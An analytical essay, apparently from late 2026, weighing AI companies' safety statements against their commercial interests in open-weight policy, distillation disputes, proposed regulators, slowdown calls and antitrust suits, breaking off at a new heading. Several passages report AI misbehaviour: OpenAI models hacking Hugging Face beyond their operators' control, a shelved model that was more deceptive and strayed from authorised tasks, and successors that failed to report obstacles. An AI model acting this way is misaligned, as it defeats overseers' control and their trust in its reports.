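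The refusal is much weaker evidence of general restraint about war. Anthropic had already agreed to drop most of its other restrictions. Goldman describes a Washington Post report that the US military was using a targeting system that included Claude to identify and prioritise targets in Iran. The limit on autonomous weapons may also be temporary, since Amodei objected that they were unreliable and offered to help the Pentagon make them more reliable.

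Anthropic's conduct since September is in some ways more informative than its original refusal. Claude was no longer at the top of the download charts and one court had upheld the label, yet the company was still fighting the case instead of accepting the Pentagon's terms. But its other business had by then grown so much that it could more easily afford to do without the Pentagon.

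## Warnings about open-weight and Chinese models

OpenAI can update the safety filters on the models it supplies to the Pentagon, but the developer of an open-weight model loses that control once it is released, because anyone can download, run and modify its trained parameters. OpenAI and Anthropic, which mostly sell access to closed models, have warned officials in Washington about this danger. They also lose sales to good open-weight models, so they would gain from many of the rules their warnings might produce.

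The technical argument behind the warnings about open-weight models is sound. The developer of a closed model trains it to refuse dangerous requests and checks users' requests and the model's answers on its own servers. The Chinese technology site IT168 (2026) explained that anyone who runs a downloaded copy can remove those checks, rewrite the model's standing instructions and train it further, without the developer seeing any of the requests. A company can withdraw a closed model that turns out to be dangerous, but not one that thousands of people have already downloaded.

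Open weights also help people who defend computer systems. After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the platform tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial closed models, which refused on security grounds. It then used open models that it could run itself. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) described the attack as a live test of Amodei's argument that open models are harder to control, but it was a poor test because OpenAI was running the models itself and still lost control of them. OpenAI could at least shut its models down, though, which no developer could do with a downloaded model of the same ability.

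### What a cheap model does to prices

Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. In blind front-end coding tests run by the evaluator Arena, developers preferred it to every leading US model, including Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that K3 might rival those models "at a fraction of the cost". Lü's *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？* (2026), in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, cited data putting the average performance gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones at 3.3%.

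Open-weight models are free to download, so customers pay only for computing power, and any cloud company can compete to supply it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a business spends $100,000 a month on a closed model and finds that an open one costing a fifth as much can do 70% of the work. Moving that work cuts its monthly bill to $44,000, and the closed developer loses $70,000 a month in revenue unless it lowers its prices. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public that summer, which gave them an unusually strong reason to worry about their margins.

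### The open letter of July 2026

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* cites news reports from 20 July that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones, although the United States had no detailed standards yet. By the end of the week, officials were defending open-weight models in general while accusing Moonshot of copying Fable, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). The Commerce Department was also investigating whether Chinese companies were getting advanced American chips.

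Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that 25 companies and organisations published on 24 July, asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models and to give startups and researchers more access to computing power. The signatories argued that open models strengthen competition, free customers from dependence on one supplier, and let many more people find and fix flaws. They included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Andreessen Horowitz and Hugging Face, but not OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

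Lü concluded that OpenAI was protecting its business by refusing to sign. But Yang reports in *黄仁勋首推、马斯克转发* that Altman had said on the Friday that he wanted America to win in both open and proprietary models. OpenAI and Google both signed over the weekend. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed by the time Microsoft announced that the list was closed.

OpenAI's signature is no better evidence of its views than the earlier absence of one. The letter did not commit anyone to releasing a model, opposing a particular bill or spending money. That same week, Axios had reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. OpenAI can reconcile the two positions, since it already offered an open model and wanted a national framework for evaluating new ones. It could also decide for itself which restrictions were "premature". Refusing to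 sign would have made it look afraid of competition just before its stock-market listing, so it had a good reason to sign regardless of its views.

### Anthropic's explanation for staying out

Anthropic's absence attracted more attention once Google and OpenAI had signed. Kai-Fu Lee, who founded a Chinese startup that makes open models, wrote that who had not signed was "far more interesting than who did", as TNW reported. Amodei replied on Anthropic's website on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

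Amodei mainly feared that an authoritarian government would build stronger AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression, which it could do without publishing the weights. He also worried that criminals or terrorists would misuse powerful models, but a ban that applied to American businesses would not stop them. He wrote that such a ban "would protect US AI companies from competition", and that this had never been his goal.

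Amodei agreed with much of the letter but not with its claims about safety. The signatories had argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', but he thought attackers might benefit more. In biology, he suggested, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years even in the best case. He wanted tests to settle such questions before each release.

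Amodei asked for three measures instead of a ban: stricter controls on chips for China, a crackdown on large-scale copying of American models, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. The first two would burden Anthropic very little and slow its Chinese competitors. The third would also apply to Anthropic. He pointed out that he had stated the same concerns six months earlier, before Kimi K3 appeared. That is evidence against the theory that he invented them in response to K3, though Anthropic had the same commercial interest in January.

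By November the US government had done part of what Amodei wanted. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that the government tightened Chinese developers' access to advanced computing outside China, and that Moonshot expected the usual six months between its major releases to become a year or more if it lost all access to overseas computing. *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that such delays would give OpenAI, Google and Anthropic more time to keep their professional customers. Anthropic stands to get some of the commercial benefit of a ban without having asked for one. Amodei's national security argument for chip controls may be right, but Anthropic would benefit equally if it were wrong.

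### Nvidia's interest in openness

Nvidia sells the chips that both open and closed models run on, so it gains from almost every new model. Open models especially benefit it because they spread demand across thousands of buyers instead of a few large laboratories with bargaining power. Lü reported that Nvidia planned to invest $26 billion in open-weight models over five years, partly to make its hardware the industry standard. Nvidia also invests in AI laboratories, and it would lose sales under the export controls that Amodei favours.

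Other signatories had their own reasons. According to Lü, Microsoft was OpenAI's largest shareholder and did not want to depend on a single supplier of closed models, while Meta could undercut its competitors' subscriptions by giving models away. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator invest in startups that can't afford to train large models themselves.

Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, asked when Nvidia would open CUDA, the software that ties many AI programs to its chips. Developers responded with lists of projects that Nvidia had already opened. The question is a little unfair, because the letter did not claim that every product should be open. Yet by opening CUDA, Nvidia could show that it values openness even at its own expense. The letter doesn't show that, because it encourages customers to run more models on Nvidia's chips.

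The signatories weakened their case by admitting that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Mozilla and the Linux Foundation, which don't sell AI chips, also signed, so Nvidia's interest can't explain all the support for the letter. That interest is also not evidence for or against the safety of open models.

### The accusations of distillation

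In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many thousands of questions, records the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about developers who distill a competitor's model without permission.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's abilities. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers used services that resell it.

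| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Main evidence Anthropic described |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Shared payment methods, synchronised traffic, and request data that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Request data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request data, infrastructure, and timing that matched its public product plans |

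MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the exchanges. During its campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release, a coordinated change that ordinary customers would be unlikely to make. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions, according to Just Security.

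Anthropic's evidence is detailed, but its post describes the logs without publishing them, and some of the corroboration came from unnamed partners. The number of exchanges also doesn't measure how much the Chinese models improved as a result. Anthropic published this evidence before it released Fable, so the White House's accusation in July is a separate matter. Huang Zhenxin, who runs Kimi's enterprise business, denied that K3 was a distilled copy and credited its improvement to original architecture work. His denial could be true even if Moonshot distilled earlier Claude models.

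Anthropic also uses distillation to defend export controls on chips. The company wrote that outsiders wrongly took rapid Chinese progress as proof that the controls don't work, when much of that progress came from distilling American models. This may be true, but it allows Anthropic to treat slow Chinese progress as a success for the controls and fast progress as a result of distillation. To test the claim, an outsider would need to know how good the Chinese models would have been without distillation.

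American developers have also faced complaints about using other people's work. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) notes that Nvidia, Apple and Anthropic allegedly trained models on a dataset containing pirated e-books and YouTube subtitles. Anthropic's complaint about fake accounts may still be justified, but if the allegation is true, the complaint is less convincing as a general defence of intellectual property.

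The open letter's signatories and Amodei disagreed less about remedies than their public dispute suggested. The signatories opposed sweeping restrictions on distillation but accepted "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" against unlawful copying, and Amodei endorsed that part of the letter. He also conceded that companies can often identify the accounts involved only after a lot of distillation has happened (TNW, 2026). In October, Anthropic added technical defences, including limits on how users can alter a conversation's history. At that point the government had not put any Chinese developer on its trade blacklist over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

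### Two theories of self-interested regulation

The economist George Stigler described regulatory capture in 1971. In the simplest cases, an industry corrupts its regulator. Third Bit's *Regulatory Capture* (2026) gives the example of the US agency that regulated offshore drilling, whose staff accepted gifts and illegal payments from oil companies before the Deepwater Horizon explosion of 2010. Even when the regulator is not corrupt, a company can profit from strict rules if complying costs its rivals more.

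Suppose a closed developer spends $6 on a job that costs an open-weight rival $7. If customers see no difference in quality, competition holds the price at about $7 and the closed developer earns about $1. A new safety rule then adds $1 to the closed developer's costs and $4 to the rival's. The rival must now charge at least $11 to cover its costs, so the closed developer can charge almost that much and earn nearly $4, while truthfully saying that it supports a rule that raises its own costs.

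Amodei opposed a ban on Chinese open-weight models, although it would have cost Anthropic nothing and, as he explained, would have benefited companies like his. A company that wanted only to raise its rivals' costs should have welcomed the ban. His opposition is therefore evidence against the simplest form of the theory, but it is fairly weak, because the White House was already defending open models and opposing a ban helped him answer his critics.

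Bruce Yandle's theory of "bootleggers and Baptists" describes alliances like one in parts of the American South. Baptists there supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers gained because the legal shops had to close. The Baptists supplied a respectable argument that the bootleggers could not have made themselves. The R Street Institute, a think tank, compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists, which would make developers of closed models the bootleggers.

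Anthropic employs people who sincerely fear powerful AI, and it also sells a product that competes with open models. Open models have sincere defenders too. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". Nvidia can make the same argument and benefit by selling more chips.

The Baptists in Yandle's theory can be right, so the useful cases are those where principle and profit would lead a company to support different rules. Mandatory testing is one such case for Anthropic. In June 2026 a Commerce Department order restricting foreign access forced the company to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), and it restored Fable 5 only around the start of July. Amodei therefore knew how government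 intervention could hurt Anthropic when he repeated his call for mandatory tests in July.

### Safety research as a reason not to regulate

Yew and Judge warn that companies use safety work to avoid binding rules. Critics of Anthropic usually fear the opposite, that safety arguments will produce too much regulation. Yew and Judge adapt a distinction from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who argued in 2003 that people can reduce the burden of a law by avoiding the law or by changing it. Companies usually change laws by lobbying, but Yew and Judge think technical work can serve the same purpose.

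Their best example is the testing of models for dangerous abilities. Companies present these tests as rigorous enough to support their voluntary safety policies, but describe the science behind them as too new to support strict laws. In his 2024 response to California's SB 1047, Amodei wrote that the field's immaturity was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early", and OpenAI had made a similar point to the US government in 2023. More research then makes the voluntary system look more credible, while companies can keep calling the science too immature for legislation.

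Developers of open models have made similar arguments about safety and innovation. Google told the EU that the AI Act should not cover open-source software because such software was critical to innovation, and the final law largely exempted it. The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, asked for exemptions for open models throughout SB 1047. Meta would have benefited from these exemptions, although critics disputed whether its Llama models were open source.

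Yew and Judge's argument concerns how the technical work affects regulation. They do not claim that the work is useless or that companies are insincere about it. Their evidence that companies make these arguments is clearer than their evidence that the arguments change laws. The EU exemption suggests that they might, but many other people also wanted it. AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* has the same limitation. It identifies 249 cases in 100 articles about AI policy that fit patterns of corporate capture, but a case can fit a pattern without having succeeded.

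Amodei's later conduct partly answers the criticism. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summer 2026 essay, he wrote that transparency laws had been the right approach while the risks were unclear, but that it was now time for binding rules. If he had only wanted to delay regulation, he could have kept calling the science immature. Anthropic had called its own test results ambiguous that February, when it dropped its promise to pause. A regulator would need better tests than those to justify blocking a model.

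### Who would pay for the three proposed regulators

Amodei, Altman and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, each proposed a new oversight body in summer 2026. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compared the proposals and warned that certification would be much harder for startups and open-source developers than for the large companies. The size of that difference depends on how the oversight body is designed.

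| | Amodei | Hassabis | Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft | The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), among others |
| Which models it covers | Those above a threshold of computing power | Those above a score on regularly updated benchmarks | Left open |
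| Main power | The government may block or reverse a release | Voluntary review up to 30 days before release, later required for the US market | Access to the technology for countries and companies that follow the rules |
| Who would bear most of the cost | Frontier developers, especially those that publish their weights | Frontier developers, which would also provide most of the funding | Countries and companies outside the forum |

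Under Amodei's version, a developer could not release a powerful model that failed third-party tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control or automated AI research. This would be harder on developers of open models, because nobody can recall downloaded weights and a cautious regulator would demand more evidence before approving their release. Amodei also wants developers to protect their weights against theft, which makes little sense for a company that intends to publish them. The law firm Mishcon de Reya considered Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns credible but warned that restricting access might favour large AI companies.

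Amodei's proposal sets a threshold based on computing power, which works against Anthropic's interest. Distillation produces a capable model with much less computing power, so the threshold might miss the very Chinese models he complains about. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes measuring ability directly, which would catch them. He would also exempt all models below the frontier, including those from startups and universities. A company trying to burden small competitors would have left that exemption out, although the exemption would not help an open-weight developer that had reached the frontier.

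In his *Financial Times* article, Altman suggested that his forum would make AI available to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules". OpenAI sells that AI, so countries that joined would get access to its products, and those that stayed out might lose it. Open-weight models weaken that threat, because an excluded country could download Kimi K3. SiliconANGLE noted that enforcement remained the open question, since inspectors can examine an aircraft much more easily than a model in training. Until Altman says who would inspect OpenAI and what the inspectors could forbid, nobody can estimate what his proposal would cost the company.

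Hassabis's proposal attracted the most support. Altman, Musk and Anthropic's Jack Clark all praised it, and three days after he published it Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy. Industry funding would spare taxpayers and pay for expert staff, but it would make the body depend on the companies it judged. Hassabis would put independent experts and open-source representatives on its board. He also wants the frontier laboratories to help develop its first tests, with the body taking over only once it has enough expertise to write tests the laboratories haven't seen.

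## Calls to slow AI development from companies still racing

While proposing new regulators in 2026, the leading AI companies also began to talk about slowing down. Anthropic and OpenAI each published several statements on the subject between June and November. At first they wanted the world to be able to slow down later if it had to, though some news outlets reported their early statements as calls for an immediate pause. By September they were asking the whole industry to slow down, but Anthropic did not announce substantial delays of its own until the end of November.

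### What the companies asked for

On 4 June, Marina Favaro and co-founder Jack Clark wrote in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its own systems. They warned that AI might eventually design its successors without human help, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. They thought it would be good for the world to have "the option to slow or ..." frontier development. They added that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if developers could verify that their rivals had really stopped. This forecast depended on a verification system that did not exist, and the company promised only to help build one, organise discussions and publish the results.

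Fortune wrote in the headline of *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) that the company "urges a global pause on development". The German technology site heise online reported in *Skynet scenario* that Anthropic was calling for a global slowdown. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* was more accurate, reporting only that the leading companies "should be ready to slow down".

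OpenAI followed on 8 June. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) proposed an international organisation that could, among other things, slow frontier development "when needed". In the same post, they also planned to speed up OpenAI's own research. They put an automated AI researcher first among the company's three goals and expected AI to do a significant fraction of its research by March 2028. They argued that people would need such systems to make enough progress on safety.

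On 28 July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies published a petition, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Fortune, 2026). Amodei and Pachocki signed, and Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the text. Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape its language (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Employees therefore risked little by signing, but their number still shows that worry about the pace of development was common among the people responsible for it.

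The requests became more urgent in September. In a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), lawmakers urged the laboratories to negotiate a common framework for pacing development that third parties could verify. Two days later Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. Mitchell (2026) reported in *OpenAI scientist urges slowdown on AI race amid safety fears* that Pachocki favoured voluntary slowdowns and shared safety thresholds with outside enforcement. Mink pointed out in *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown* that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra just days before, with confident claims about its alignment.

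On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace" because AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer and OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face. He feared that a similar but more capable group of AI agents could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but he now believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

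Amodei's plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek a deal with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Evaluators can report whether a company keeps its promises, but Anthropic had not yet promised to slow down. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators.

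The table compares what the speakers wanted from everyone with what they promised to do themselves. The release dates of the two Fable models come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief*.

| Statement in 2026 | What it asked for | Speaker's own promise | Releases and share sales nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 4 June | The option to slow or pause | Research and discussions | Anthropic had just filed confidentially to sell shares, and released Fable 5 on 9 June |
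| OpenAI, 8 June | An international body able to slow development | None to slow down | OpenAI announced its own confidential filing |
| Staff petition, 28 July | Government help to make a slowdown possible | None | Both companies were preparing to list |
| Amodei, 12 September | Slower progress across the industry | Embedded evaluators | Anthropic was still preparing its listing |
| OpenAI, September | Global rules on when to slow or stop | Work on voluntary standards without waiting for government | OpenAI had just launched GPT-6 Astra |
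| Amodei, 30 November | A law with waiting periods and limits on capability | A 14-day wait and a delay of at least six weeks | Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 on 9 November and then listed its shares |

### The charge that the warnings are marketing

The confidential filings and the June statements came within days of each other. The Miami Herald wrote that Anthropic's safety message and its growth plans ran "on the same calendar". Outlook Business quoted Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, who said Anthropic wanted people to discuss "an option they don't actually plan to take" before its share sale. David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, complained that the company warned of catastrophe and then raced ahead.

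*When AI builds itself* included figures that would have interested investors. Favaro and Clark wrote that the typical Anthropic engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, and that Claude could make a small training program run about 52 times faster. These figures support a high share price as well as they support a warning about self-improving AI. But Favaro and Clark also wrote that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity and that their staff's own estimates were probably too high, caveats that a company interested only in hype could have left out.

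Amodei has worked on AI's risks since 2016, so the share sale can't explain why he warns about them, though it might explain the timing of a particular warning from Anthropic. In January 2026, months before the filing, Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* made almost the opposite complaint. Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, thought Amodei's proposals were too timid for someone who expected extremely powerful AI within a year or two. California had taken almost three years after ChatGPT's launch to pass a fairly light transparency law, so Hashim saw little hope of stricter rules arriving in time if companies asked for transparency first. Loud warnings with modest requests would suit a company that wanted to look responsible while giving up little, but also one that expected Congress to reject anything stronger.

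Amodei later rejected the related charge that he wanted regulation to protect Anthropic. Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying that the company tried "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies". But a slowdown that applied equally to every developer would not disadvantage them all equally, because if they all stopped for six months, the leader would still be ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown, and was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Amodei himself said a benefit of slowing down together was that developers could do so "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

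In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Resigning is usually a far greater sacrifice than signing a petition that one's employer supports, and Coxon left about two months before the shares began trading. The resignation is good evidence that the fear inside the company was real, but not that Anthropic was acting on it, since an employee who thought so would have had less reason to leave.

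The companies' standard reply is that slowing down alone achieves little. Favaro and Clark wrote that one laboratory could pause immediately, but this would mainly change which company was ahead. Semafor reported that Amodei and Hassabis had both said earlier in the year that a slower pace would be safer but that they could not slow down unilaterally. This is the prisoner's dilemma again. It is a reasonable argument against a long unilateral pause but a much weaker one against a delay of a few weeks, which a leading company can survive and which both companies had tried by the end of the year.

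### Two models held back

Before any of these statements, Anthropic had kept one model from the public. On 7 April it revealed that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. It offered the model only to selected organisations, through its Project Glasswing programme, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. By Anthropic's account, Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in the first weeks. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them.

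Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much revenue the restriction cost. Nine weeks later, the company released Fable 5, a model of the same class with more safeguards. If an unrestricted Mythos Preview would have raised sales by a tenth in those nine weeks, Anthropic gave up about $330 million at its early March revenue rate. The loss may have been smaller, because the company was short of computing power that spring and might have struggled to serve many more customers.

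In return, Anthropic got enormous publicity for the power of its model and the care it had taken. But Axios wrote that the announcement also pushed the Trump administration to act as the industry's gatekeeper, and in June the Commerce Department's order forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for a time. If Anthropic had planned the episode as advertising, it would probably have regretted it.

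But Anthropic did not stop using Mythos Preview itself. In March it had asked 130 employees on its research teams how much the model helped them, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI. Restricting the model made misuse less likely but did not slow the race, and may have given Anthropic an advantage, since most of its competitors could not use the model. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard made a similar objection in a June post that Willison (2026) quoted. He argued that a company that wanted to slow recursive self-improvement would let everyone else use its best model and stop using it for frontier research. Howard didn't want a slowdown himself, but his test is a good one because it helps show whether a company fears the technology or its competitors.

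In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

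OpenAI kept selling GPT-6 Astra and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so it lost only the extra sales a somewhat better model might have brought in over a month or so. At its February revenue of about $2 billion a month, a 5% increase would have been worth roughly $100 million. The publicity made OpenAI look careful, but customers also learned that it had trained a more deceptive model.

OpenAI's decision to shelve the model was consistent with what Pachocki had written three weeks earlier, but a purely selfish company might have done the same. After the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI could expect lawsuits, new rules and lost customers if another model exceeded its instructions. The decision is therefore good evidence that the company's tests can stop a release, but weaker evidence of its leaders' motives.

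OpenAI wrote in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that the replacement models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work. The announcement did not include the same comparison with GPT-6.1 Astra, so outsiders can't tell how much the extra weeks improved the models.

### The antitrust problem

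If slowing down alone achieves little, AI developers could agree to slow down together, but that may be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If four carmakers agreed to launch no new models for two years, they would save money and their customers would be stuck with older cars. AI developers that agreed to delay better models would be doing something similar, even if their aim was to prevent a disaster. A company may still decide independently to delay its own models.

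Amodei acknowledged the problem in his September essay. He wrote that government mediation would help and that companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for certain conversations about safety. Two days later Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or for legislation. The next day Lehane confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

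On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the newer name of Musk's AI company) on behalf of paying subscribers. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that they built the case almost entirely from public statements. They say Amodei's essay was the offer and his rivals' favourable replies were the acceptance. They argue that Amodei showed he knew the plan was legally risky by asking for a waiver, and that the companies showed intent by going ahead without one. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. If they win, the companies must pay three times the damages. For example, if slower progress had cost each of ten million subscribers $10, the companies would owe $300 million.

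The plaintiffs must prove that the companies made an agreement and did not just express similar opinions. This may be difficult without internal documents, especially since both Anthropic and OpenAI released new frontier models that November. The plaintiffs would also have to show that subscribers lost something. But the suit gives lawyers a reason to tell executives to say less about slowing down, which would make any joint effort harder to organise and harder for outsiders to follow.

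Opinions differ on whether the companies needed an antitrust waiver. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that they already have several legal ways to work together on safety. Sharing the results of a test for biological weapons is easier to defend than agreeing on a release date, because it does not directly limit what anyone sells. When the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked experts about a coordinated slowdown in November for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

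Others suspected the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption a ruse. The Trump administration dismissed it as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 described the exemption that companies had sought from Congress and regulators as broad, whereas Amodei had written about a narrow one. The difference matters because permission to discuss dangerous test results would do little for profits, but permission to agree on how quickly to improve products could let the largest companies spend less while charging the same prices. Under Altman's approach, companies do not ask for either kind of permission, but they are left to decide for themselves when safety work becomes a cartel.

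The subscribers object that the companies agreed to slow down, but a second lawsuit uses the same kind of evidence to seek a halt. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity and ask the court to block further development of the most advanced models under California's laws against unfair business practices, as Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

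The two suits make public warnings more expensive but not much better evidence of sincerity, because sincere and cynical executives would receive the same legal bills. The suits also give both kinds of executive a reason to act alone, since a company that delays its own model without consulting anyone is not party to an agreement.

### What a company could do alone

OpenAI had acted alone that summer. Fortune (2026) reported that it paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face hack, and that its largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, were still on hold in mid-August. OpenAI had just lost control of its models, so this was more an emergency measure than a voluntary sacrifice. Still, it showed that a leading laboratory could stop part of its work and remain competitive.

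Anthropic went further on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but proposed a law requiring waiting periods before a frontier model could help improve its successors. He recommended 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic itself would wait 14 days, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The company also postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January at the earliest. It paused general releases of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, and began moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, according to Parekh.

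The 14-day wait is a partial version of Howard's test. It delays Anthropic very little after a small improvement in its models, and much more after the kind of sudden leap that Amodei fears. To use invented figures, if the old model let Anthropic's researchers do two days' work in one and the new model raised this to 2.2, waiting 14 days would set the company back by about 1.3 days, and waiting 90 days by about eight. If the new model let them do four days' work in one, a 14-day wait would set the company back by a week.

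The delay to pretraining is a larger sacrifice. Amodei noted that American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic could lose much of any lead in six weeks. He said no safety incident had caused the delay, and that the company had used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. A January start may also have suited Anthropic because it expected a lot of new computing capacity by December. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, so investors evidently did not regard the news as a disaster.

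In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed several of the legal proposals but questioned the strategy behind them. Amodei argues that Anthropic can pull competitors towards better safety practices more effectively when it leads, and he says it has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agreed that the company sometimes accepts a short-term loss to do the right thing, but said that at other times it doesn't. He also pointed out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can still set an example from second place, which would let Anthropic wait longer than 14 days.

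The simplest way for Anthropic to make Amodei's call more credible would be to adopt the 60-day waiting period he wants the law to require. Anthropic describes its current measures as experiments, so it can drop them whenever a rival gets ahead. It could give up some of that freedom by writing the waiting period into the safety framework that California can enforce. A public finding that Anthropic had broken its own rule would be a stronger deterrent than the fine, which would be trivial.

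Outside evaluators could make such a promise much easier to check. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, assess its models and safety practices. METR reported in November that AI help was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast. If METR could also publish the dates when each model was ready and when researchers began using it, outsiders would know whether Anthropic had waited. OpenAI could let evaluators do the same, and publish the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed alongside its successor's results.

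A company could also announce that it would wait longer if its competitors did. In the game where each developer prefers to slow down if the other does, that offer might change a rival's decision. But it closely resembles what the subscribers' lawyers call an illegal proposal. A company can avoid that problem by waiting regardless of its competitors, or by lobbying for a law that makes all of them wait.

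## What Anthropic told investors

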